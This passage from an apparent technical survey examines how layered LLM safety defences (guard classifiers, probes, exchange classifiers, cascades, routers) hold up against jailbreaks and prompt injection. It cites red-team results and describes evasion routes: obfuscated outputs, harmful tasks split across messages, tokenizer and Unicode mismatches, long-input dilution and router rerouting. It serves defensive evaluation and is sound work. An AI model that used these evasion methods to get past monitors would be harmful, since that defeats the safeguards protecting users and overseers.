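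The failures of two different components were therefore no more correlated than the results of two runs of the same attack with no defence. That doesn't make the components independent, but this experiment gives no basis for attributing the overlap to them. Much of the overlap arose because some behaviours are easier to elicit from Vicuna than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded without any defence, the average φ for these pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in software.

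The attacker model led to the same conclusion. Its runs against the undefended model had an average φ of 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded that average, by 0.03.

### Blocking prompts that would have failed anyway

To measure prompt-level co-failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every component the same 800 prompts, which were the final results of eight genetic searches. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of 1 because neither blocked any of the prompts. Both passed on the target model's own response every time, so their results matched each other and those of the undefended model. A φ of 1 would normally mean that two components share every weakness, so without the undefended model for comparison, a developer could wrongly conclude that these inactive components have a common flaw.

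A component can also block many prompts and still add little. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. The pattern of attack successes and failures was therefore almost identical to the undefended model's (φ = 0.965). The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but they included many that would have succeeded.

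### The whole stack under attack

For the final measurement, Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the components into a veto stack with a fixed order: the text filters and probes, then the guard classifier, then the two components that change how the model generates its answer. The guard classifier blocked so much of the genetic search that they could not measure any effect from the other six components, so they also attacked those six without the classifier, as well as four pairs of components.

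| Stack around Vicuna | Success against the assembled stack | Predicted from separate tests | Best single component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven components | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard classifier | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
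| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The predictions are the share of behaviours on which every component in the stack had failed when attacked alone.

Against all seven components together, the attack succeeded in 2% of attempts, but the stack also refused most of the benchmark's harmless requests. The 2% is too close to the guard classifier's own 3% to show any benefit from the other six components. Without the guard classifier, the attack succeeded in 57% of attempts. Multiplying the attack's success rates against each of the six remaining components would have given about 14%, and even the prediction that allows for overlap was 47%. The perturbation aggregator, the best of the six, let through 65% of attempts on its own. Adding the other five therefore reduced the attack's success rate by about 7 percentage points, and this reduction is uncertain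 because the 95% intervals of the two rates overlap. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger component alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the predictions were too low because the components interact once assembled. That may be part of the reason, but randomness in the attack searches could explain much of the gap. A behaviour counts towards the prediction only if several separate searches all succeed on it, whereas an attacker facing the assembled stack needs only one search to succeed.

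The runs against the undefended model show how large this effect can be. Each run succeeded on about 74% of behaviours, with a φ of 0.62 between runs, so by the joint-failure formula two runs both succeeded on only about 67%. If these had been tests of two components, a developer would have predicted a 67% attack success rate for a stack with no safeguards, when the actual rate was 74%. The errors for the four pairs were about as large, at 7 to 9 points, and whatever their cause, the separate tests made the stack look stronger than it was.

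On Llama-2, the genetic search succeeded in about 15% of attempts with no defence and in none of 300 against all seven components. Without the guard classifier, the other six let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests. The best of the six let through 5.3% on its own, so here too adding the other five brought no visible benefit.

These results come from two small, old models, one benchmark and single-message jailbreaks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven components in only one order, so the results may not hold for another. The grading was noisy enough to blur small differences between components, but not the difference between 74% and 3%. They report the attacker model's results only for single components, so we don't know how the full stack would do against this attack, which often got past its guard classifier. Their method also needs components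 that sometimes fail, so it is least informative about the strongest safeguards.

### From image classifiers to language models

Before language models were in wide use, researchers had already asked whether weak defences add up to a strong one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing an image slightly. They tested three combined defences against an attacker who knew everything about the models and the defences. They measured how much each combination helped by comparing how much the attacker had to change an image.

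One defence combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The attacker needed a change of size 0.18 to defeat all three, up from 0.11 with no detector, and people still couldn't see the change. Another defence compared the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies. Combining two ways of simplifying the image required a 23% larger change than the better one alone on handwritten digits, but a smaller change on small colour photographs. The third defence, a group of specialised classifiers, required an 81% larger change than a single classifier, which He and colleagues still considered small.

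Part of the reason was that images made to fool one detector often fooled another, though how often depended heavily on which detector they were made to fool. Images that defeated either of two detectors also defeated the third in more than 90% of cases, so adding the third would have stopped very few of them. But images made to defeat the third fooled each of the others only about a fifth of the time. A single measure of similarity between two detectors would not show this difference.

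*ATHENA* (2020) argued that two or three weak image defences are too few to handle every type of attacker, but that those in a larger and more varied set can complement one another.

The same argument about adaptive attackers came up again with language models. By March 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) had reported breaking all eight agent defences it examined. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, then attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some of these added instructions to the prompt or trained the model on known attacks, while others placed a detector around the model or relied on a check that was meant to be secret.

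The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Success against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, rose from 2% with a benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% with theirs. The most resistant of the four detectors, PIGuard, still let through 71% of attacks. The researchers gave the automated attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. In the tests on detectors, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score, which a deployer can withhold from outsiders.

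Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, and that adding more detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem. This fits what He and colleagues found with images. However, Nasr and colleagues attacked each of the 12 defences in isolation to get the success rates they report, so a deployer choosing between one detector and two can't tell from those rates how much harder a second detector would make the attack.

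In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) attacked an assembled pipeline, and their staged attack raised the success rate from 0% to 71%, as described earlier.

### Defences that held up better

Later studies have mostly confirmed that fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, though by varying amounts. On one small open model, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that models resisted prompt injections less well as the attacking system became more capable, but the Gemini models' external protections were switched off, so the study did not test a stack.

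Defences in ordinary code have done better in some of these tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only output filtering in the application's own code prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. But a secret is a known piece of text, so code can check for it far more easily than it can decide whether advice is dangerous.

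Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules about what the agent may do. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, succeeded in 2.6% of attempts. Since it did slightly worse than the ordinary attacks, it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues used a single hand-written attack template and a small model, and they say the result doesn't establish that such defences hold in general.

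*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports the strongest results in favour of stacking, from tests of 19 jailbreak attacks and combinations of 15 defences. Two input guards that separately cut attack success by 54% and 70% cut it by 82% together. The most protective combination the paper recommends, with components before and after the model, cut it by 97%. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, that combination cut attack success by 100% and 96%, and refused about 8% of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. The gains shrank as stacks grew. Adding a fourth output guard to the best group of three raised the reduction only from 86.7% to 87.6%.

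These numbers look incompatible with those from Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose pairs gained nothing. The choice of attacks probably explains the difference. Luo and Han selected the attacks that worked best on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. Testing every attack against every defence would have been impractical, and choosing attacks separately for each defence could have biased the comparison. Their results are therefore good evidence that stacking stops people who reuse known jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that it stops someone who studies the stack first. People who reuse known jailbreaks may be a large share of the attackers a deployed system meets, and Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers.

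### How to test an assembled stack

A test should start from the system as it will run, with the same components, order, thresholds and target model, and let the attacker search for attacks against the whole system. If one component blocks nearly everything, the tester should repeat the attack without it to see what protection would remain if an attacker got past it. Separate tests of the components are still worth running because they take little effort and show which components do nothing, but they can't replace an attack on the whole system.

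The tester also needs to run the same attack against the model with no components, using at least as large a budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed's work on Llama-2 shows how an undefended rate can mislead. The genetic search succeeded in 50% of attempts against the perturbation aggregator and only 15% against the undefended model, so the component appeared to help the attacker. But when they sent the undefended model the prompts from one run against the aggregator, 42% succeeded. The difference arose mostly because that search had found stronger prompts. Testers can catch this kind of error by giving the undefended model the prompts from every other search, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did.

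Even when a test includes an undefended model for comparison, a tester who looks only at the total refusal rate can credit a component with the model's own refusals. When a guard classifier blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so a tester can count blocks and model refusals separately. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, did this for one guard classifier around two open models. When the guard read disguised requests as an attacker would send them, it produced 41% to 45% of the refusals, and the models produced the rest. Its share rose to 99% when the test gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which a deployed guard would never see. Its share was 0% when the harmful text arrived in an image, which this guard couldn't read. Zhang and colleagues found that some released testing code supplies the plain request by default, so a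 tester should check what text each component receives.

Repeated runs are necessary because these searches depend partly on chance. After two runs on Vicuna, no pair of components had exceeded the correlation between undefended runs, but after three, five pairs had. On Llama-2, the three comparisons between undefended runs gave φ values of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, so a tester who stopped after two runs would have seen only the 0.50. Like rare joint misses, very low success rates take many attempts to demonstrate, and three runs over the same 100 behaviours provide less information than 300 independent attempts would.

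The tester should use more than one family of attacks, including some that the developer did not use while building the stack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls for both these held-out attacks and a new adaptive search. Held-out attacks test whether the protection extends beyond familiar cases, while the adaptive search tests whether the defence has created a different route for attack. Human attackers should also take part. On a subset of the cases that Nasr and colleagues studied, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a group of human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

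Any success rate from such a test should come with the attacks used, their budgets and the target model.

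## Components that each see part of the exchange

Some harm is detectable only when several texts are read together, and no single component reads them all. For example, a model might reply, "Yes, but use twice as much." An output classifier that doesn't see the question has no grounds for blocking this reply, and an input classifier has to judge the question before the model answers. Adjusting either classifier's threshold doesn't give it the missing text.

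### Separate input and output classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the model's output as the model writes it. The researchers expected some outputs to make no sense on their own, so they also trained the input classifier to block requests that tried to set up a code or otherwise disguise the answer. The input classifier therefore had to predict which answers the output classifier would be unable to interpret.

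Cunningham and colleagues later found two classes of attack that got past this design. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble. Output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only alongside the request. A model performs worse while it follows such instructions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce performance less.

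Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with their exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then adds the response in batches of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) as the model writes. They could use an ordinary input classifier for this, without special training. Reading the response also helps against scattered requests, because the model often reassembles the pieces when it starts to answer, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers the classifier has already learned to block.

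### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by paying people to attack them. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the eight questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards.

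Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 to the exchange classifier. The discovery rate fell by slightly more than half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand queries. The exchange classifier also refused a smaller share of production traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%, so the improvement did not come from refusing more traffic.

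The counts alone are weak evidence. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about 13 × 226/695 = 4.2 vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of finding 2 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 2) = e^(−4.2) × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2) ≈ 0.21

An exchange classifier no better than its predecessor would therefore do this well about 20% of the time. The old rate rests on only 13 events, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the probability to about 25%. Queries also aren't independent trials, because one person may send many while developing a single attack.

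The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break than the old system. Four of the 13 attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and by the attackers' own estimates these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours, but one attack is too few to establish a trend.

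The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. A more serious difference is that the component that checks the output changed from a small internal model to a trained version of the larger Claude Haiku 3.5, which is why the exchange classifier needs about 50% more compute. Some of the improvement may come from using a more capable model rather than from including the prompt. A cleaner test would use the same model twice, once with the output alone and once with the whole exchange.

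Including two later systems from the same paper, both cascades that read whole exchanges, brings the total for this approach to 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the rate were the same as for the separate classifiers, the probability of a total that low would be about 0.045. This is better evidence, although the later tests also used some new questions, different rewards and newer classifiers.

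### A prompt without its answer

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured what a classifier misses when it reads only the prompt. They sent 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had a judge label whether each response complied with a malicious request, which gave 41,944 labelled prompt-response pairs. The source datasets had labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 509 prompts (8.5%) drew a harmful response from any model. Of those, 159 drew one from exactly one model and 18 from all seven. The outcome depends on which model answers, so a label on the prompt alone cannot capture it.

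Part of the gap exists because two of the datasets marked any prompt containing a prompt injection as malicious, even if it didn't ask for anything harmful.

Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers on prompts paired with their responses. When tested without the responses, four of them blocked more safe exchanges than unsafe ones. With the responses, safe exchanges made up between 36% and 42% of those they blocked. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, performed best with the responses and hardly better than random flagging without them. A classifier trained only on prompts might have performed better without the responses, but they did not train one.

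### One message without the conversation

A user can also divide a harmful task into requests that each look innocent, so that a component reading one message at a time cannot detect the purpose. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built transcripts of an agent carrying out 582 tasks split this way, along with 583 harmless counterparts. In a second set of transcripts, a tool delivered a prompt injection. They gave several judges different views of the same transcripts, using thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless ones.

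| What the judge read | What it rated | Missed split tasks | Missed injections | First flag well timed on split tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 21.6% | 18.5% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's action | 5.7% | 0.3% | 43% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent of the tasks together | 4.4% | No usable threshold | 17% |
| Passages quoted from the conversation | The quoted passages | 6.8% | 0.5% | 50% |

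The top two rows show the effect of context most clearly, because both judges rated the agent's action and differed only in how much text they were given. Providing the whole conversation removed about three-quarters of the misses on split tasks and nearly all of the misses on injections.

More context did not help every judge. The judge that rated overall intent did well on split tasks but could hardly distinguish harmful transcripts from harmless ones on injections. This is probably because every transcript in the injection set contained the injected instruction, and the harmless ones were those in which the agent refused to follow it. A judge that rates how alarming the text is would therefore give both kinds similar ratings.

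Judges also tended to flag too early. Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. Nearly all the badly timed flags on split tasks came before that window, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag still prevents the harm, but it may also interrupt someone who would never have gone on to cause any. With most of the models tested, judges that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of control transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

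These results measure the value of context on fixed cases. Gemma 4 was the judge for the table's figures, and it also wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools. The main test did not include an adaptive attacker.

### The same content in different forms

Two components can receive the same content and process it differently. Network security researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s with intrusion detection systems, which read copies of the packets (small blocks of data) crossing a network and look for patterns that indicate an attack. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) pointed out that such a system can only predict what the receiving machine will do with a packet. Some machines accept malformed packets that others discard, and a machine that has run out of memory drops packets it would normally accept.

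Attackers can exploit this in two ways. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts data that the receiving machine rejects, and the extra data breaks up the pattern the monitor is looking for. In an evasion attack, the receiving machine accepts data that the monitor discards. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial products, and all four were vulnerable to both attacks and to a third, which overloads or crashes the monitor. The arrangement is inherently fail-open because the monitor only reads copies of the traffic, which keeps flowing when the monitor fails.

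A guard classifier may also read a different version of a prompt from the one the guarded model reads. Software has to turn a user's message or file into tokens before a model can process it, and the guard's software may do this differently.

Components can differ in normalisation, the step that replaces variant characters with standard ones. *TokSuite* (2025) tested the effect of styled Unicode characters on language models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A model whose tokenizer normalised the characters lost 9% of its accuracy on average, while models with four other tokenizers lost 58% to 62%. The study did not test guards, but a guard and a model that differ this much could interpret the same message very differently.

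Tokenizers also split ordinary text differently. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), text that took 20 tokens for one classifier took about 35 for Llama Guard. Some tokens are reserved for functions such as marking where a user's turn begins, and a tokenizer may produce one from text that a user typed. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) reports a test of 16,415 altered spellings of these markers. Without a defence, 27.3% still produced a reserved token, so a filter looking only for the exact marker would have missed them. Changing the tokenizer reduced this to zero by design, without having to anticipate each spelling.

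Language and file type can create the same mismatch. If the guarded model understands a language that the guard has barely trained on, the guard may miss a harmful request even when it receives the full text. Sharma and colleagues included translations in their training data to widen its coverage. The guard may also be unable to read some files, as Zhang and colleagues found when harmful text arrived in an image.

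#### Long inputs

A guard may accept less text than the model it protects, so its software has to cut off part of any input that is too long. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that removing either the beginning or the end leaves a gap that an attacker can use. A guard that receives the full text may still miss the harmful part.

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed harmful and harmless samples inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations at lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The miss rate rose by an average of 50 percentage points over that range, while the guards' accuracy on harmless samples hardly changed. The increase varied widely between guards:

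| Guard classifier | Miss rate at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 16.3% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | 12.1% | 20.1% | 66.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 33.9% | 74.1% | 85.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 13.6% | 86.3% | 99.9% |

Length explains only part of this. In a control test, Chen and colleagues filled the space with copies of the harmful sample, and the miss rate rose from 15% to 33%. With neutral filler, it rose from 24% to 75%. They attribute most of the decline in detection to dilution, meaning the harmful text makes up a smaller share of the input. In six of the guards, the attention given to the harmful text (the weight a model gives it in its verdict) fell by a factor of three to five.

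With the longest prompts, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs were not valid verdicts, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors. In each of those cases, a deployed stack would either let the content through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Chen and colleagues did not adapt the filler to defeat a particular guard, but anyone who writes a prompt can choose its length.

### What the remedies cost

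The most direct remedy for mismatched forms is to convert each input once and give every component, including the guarded model, the same canonical version. If only the guards receive the canonical version, the model still reads text that they have not checked. Conversion can damage legitimate text, such as mathematics or code in which unusual characters carry meaning. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) therefore recommends checking both the raw and the converted text, logging every character that the conversion removes, and testing whether the safety components and the production model handle Unicode alike. These steps add checks to every input and produce more alerts.

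A shared form also makes every component depend on one converter, so an error there affects them all. Differences between tokenizers may offer some protection. *Online Shift Detection* reports that attacks transferred poorly between classifier families. It suggests mismatched token boundaries as a reason but does not test this. Unusual tokenization can also serve as a warning. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting characters per token, because disguised text tends to break into many short tokens. This can flag a message that the guard cannot interpret but the model can.

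Probes use the guarded model's own activations, so they avoid the mismatch in tokens. They can still fail to detect harm in the content they monitor.

Giving a component more context takes more compute. A judge that rereads the whole conversation after every message does *n*(*n* + 1)/2 message readings over *n* messages. For 50 messages of equal length, that is 1,275 readings instead of 50. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier avoids most of this repetition by caching the computation for text it has already read. However, caching doesn't reduce dilution, so a judge given the whole conversation may still overlook the passage that matters.

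Dividing a long text into chunks reduces dilution. Chen and colleagues found that chunking, with settings chosen according to length, improved the average result of six guards by 22%. HaloGuard uses overlapping windows and flags the input if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes, compared with one pass over a truncated input. Each extra pass adds a chance of a false alarm. And if the harm depends on two passages too far apart to fit in one window, no pass will include both.

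The judge in the last row of Pramod and colleagues' table is a compromise that uses two model calls for each agent message. The first call quotes relevant passages from the whole conversation, and the second rates only those passages. This judge timed its flags best and missed only slightly more split tasks than the judges that rated the whole conversation. However, the second call can't recover anything the first left out.

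#### Stopping an answer partway through

Classifying a response during generation lets a stack use the answer as evidence before the model finishes. Mishra and colleagues trained their classifiers only on complete responses, but the classifiers kept about 85% to 95% of their full performance when given only the first 30% of each response. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew when the checks took place could delay the harmful part until afterwards. They also did not run the whole monitor, so they can't say how much harmful text would appear before it stopped a response.

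Training such a classifier is awkward because the labels describe complete exchanges. Two responses may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes harmful. A classifier that learns to predict the final label from every position will give that paragraph a probability of harm of about one half. When Cunningham and colleagues trained probes for this task, they multiplied the error at each position *t* by a weight

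w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A position that the probe considers harmless then has almost no weight, so the probe can treat the shared opening as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless response has a large weight, which makes sense when one alarm ends the response.

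The classifier also has to run repeatedly. In the tests in *AERIC* (2026), two of the comparison guards ran after every eight tokens, so a 400-token answer would require 50 calls. Sharma and colleagues reduced the work by reusing computation from one token to the next, and their input and output classifiers together added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The user may still see some harmful text before the system stops. Holding back the start of the answer until the first check reduces this risk but adds a delay.

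The software around a classifier must also act on its flags in time. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had flagged the harmful content. An error in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

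## Cascades and escalation

Showing every component the whole exchange takes a lot of compute. A cascade avoids most of this computation, but a harmful request has to get past only one of its two components. If the same components formed a veto stack, the request would have to get past both.

### The same two components, wired two ways

Let d₁ be the share of harmful requests that the first component flags, and d₂ the share of those flagged requests that the second component also flags. The cascade catches a request only when both flag it, so

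catch rate = d₁ × d₂

This is exact even if the two components' errors are related, as long as the developer measures d₂ on escalated cases. The second component's catch rate on all harmful requests may be different, because the first component selects which requests reach the second.

If the first component escalates 95% of harmful requests (d₁ = 0.95) and the second catches 95% of those (d₂ = 0.95), the cascade catches 90.25% of harmful requests and misses 9.75%. The first component fails to escalate 5%, and the second clears another 4.75%. In a veto stack, where either component can block a request, two independent components that each catch 95% would miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. With the same detection rates, the cascade's miss rate is therefore 39 times higher.

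A cascade misses more attacks than a veto stack but raises fewer false alarms. If two independent components each wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests, a veto stack refuses almost 4% of those requests, while a cascade refuses only 0.04%.

Overlapping misses have the opposite effect in a cascade, which misses a request if either component would miss it. Its miss rate is p₁ + p₂ − P(both miss), which falls as the overlap grows. Yang didn't test cascades, but the published counts show how large the effect could be. The rule component missed 75 of the 560 harmful actions, one judge missed 59, and both missed 7, so as a cascade they would have missed 75 + 59 − 7 = 127 actions, or 22.7%. Two judges that missed 59 each and 29 together would have missed 89, or 15.9%. The rule component and the judge are therefore the worse pair in a cascade, even though they are much better than the two judges in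 a veto stack.

### Setting the first threshold

Those calculations keep both thresholds fixed, but a developer can make the first component much more sensitive than would be acceptable if it refused requests by itself. Lowering its threshold sends more harmful exchanges to the second component, which raises d₁. It also sends more harmless ones, but their only effect is to use more compute unless the second component flags them too.

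Suppose a lower threshold raises d₁ from 0.95 to 0.995, while the share of harmless exchanges escalated rises from 2% to 10%. If d₂ stays at 0.95, the cascade's miss rate falls from 9.75% to about 5.5%. The second component would miss 5% if it checked every exchange, so escalating only about a tenth of the traffic adds about half a percentage point to the miss rate.

The average compute per exchange is c₁ + e × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute needed to run each component once and e is the share of traffic escalated. A lower threshold raises e, so the developer has to decide how much extra compute a higher d₁ is worth.

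Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two classifiers that both read whole exchanges. The second-stage classifier was a trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first-stage classifier was a model about a third of that size. They first set the second classifier's threshold so that on its own it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to test it. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The cascade uses about 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute per exchange as the second classifier would alone, and the first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute.

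The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Some of that saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which cut compute by a factor of 3 even without the cascade.

The quality of a threshold set this way depends on the collection of attacks used to set it. A new kind of attack may score below the threshold, and the miss won't appear in the second stage's records, which contain only escalated exchanges. To find such misses, a developer could also send the second stage a random sample of the exchanges that the first stage cleared, but harmful requests are so rare that the sample would have to be large.

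The first stage can also have an easier task. In OpenAI's two-tier monitor, it checks whether the content concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, while Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts. To evade a topic check, an attacker has to disguise the subject itself, but the check also escalates ordinary questions from biologists.

### What the attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues then built a second cascade, which replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe on the guarded model's activations. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system runs the Haiku 4.5 classifier and combines the two raw scores:

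final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The first stage's score therefore still affects the decision after the second stage runs. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.3, and a system that blocks above 1 would block the exchange despite the classifier's low score. In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging uses that difference, which would mostly be lost if the second component alone made the decision. On those recordings, one version of this cascade stopped more attacks than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute, with thresholds set to give both the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations.

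The table shows results from live traffic and paid attackers. Costs are relative to that of Anthropic's older system with separate input and output classifiers, whose cost is set at 100.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
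| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The probe version used about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and 8 times less than the first cascade. The second saving follows from the formula for compute per exchange. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the compute per exchange fell from 0.43 to 0.055 of a second-stage call. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the results.

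Attackers found vulnerabilities in the two-classifier cascade at almost the same rate as in the single exchange classifier. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty result therefore depends on who takes part as well as how many queries they send.

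Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the probe version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and didn't get answers to every question. Cunningham and colleagues describe this version as the most robust of their systems, but the numbers are too small to establish that. The two systems above it in the table had 7 vulnerabilities in 795,000 queries between them. At that rate, the 198,000 queries in the probe version's test would turn up about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if vulnerabilities turn up at random, a test of that size would find one or none about 48% of the time. The test does support the narrower claim that the probe version, which uses much less compute, showed no visible loss of robustness.

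### Routers as accidental cascades

A model router is a classifier that saves money by sending simple queries to a cheap language model and difficult ones to an expensive model. Its choice also determines which model's refusal training applies to a harmful request.

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers that choose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small open model. Both models are now old. The routers sent most of a benchmark's harmful prompts to Mistral, which complied with all of them, even when they contained no attack. GPT-4o refused every plain request and every request altered by one automated attack, but 60% of persuasive rewrites succeeded against it. If a router sends 80% of plain harmful requests to a model that never refuses, at least 80% of them succeed, regardless of how often the other model refuses.

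An attacker can also influence which model the router chooses. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that text added to a query could make both open-source and commercial routers send it to the stronger model, without lowering the quality of the answer. This mainly costs the operator money. Filtering out improbable text didn't reliably stop the attack. *RerouteGuard* (2026) also found four open routers vulnerable to existing attacks. An operator who needs the same protection on every query has to put the safety components around the router and all its models, so that they apply whichever model the router chooses.

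### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

When a cascade's second component is a person, an escalated action may wait some time for a decision, and evaluators have to choose how to count it. If they counted escalations as catches, a judge that escalated every action would have a miss rate of zero without deciding anything.

In Yang's study, each component could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, the rule component for 3, and the Claude judges for between 2 and 17 each. Yang found that five conclusions changed depending on whether "review" counted as caught, and in each case counting it made GPT-5.5 look better.

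| Result | Review counts as caught | Review counts as not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its failure correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which a rule component and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions it adds to those caught by three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers in its pairs with Claude judges | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

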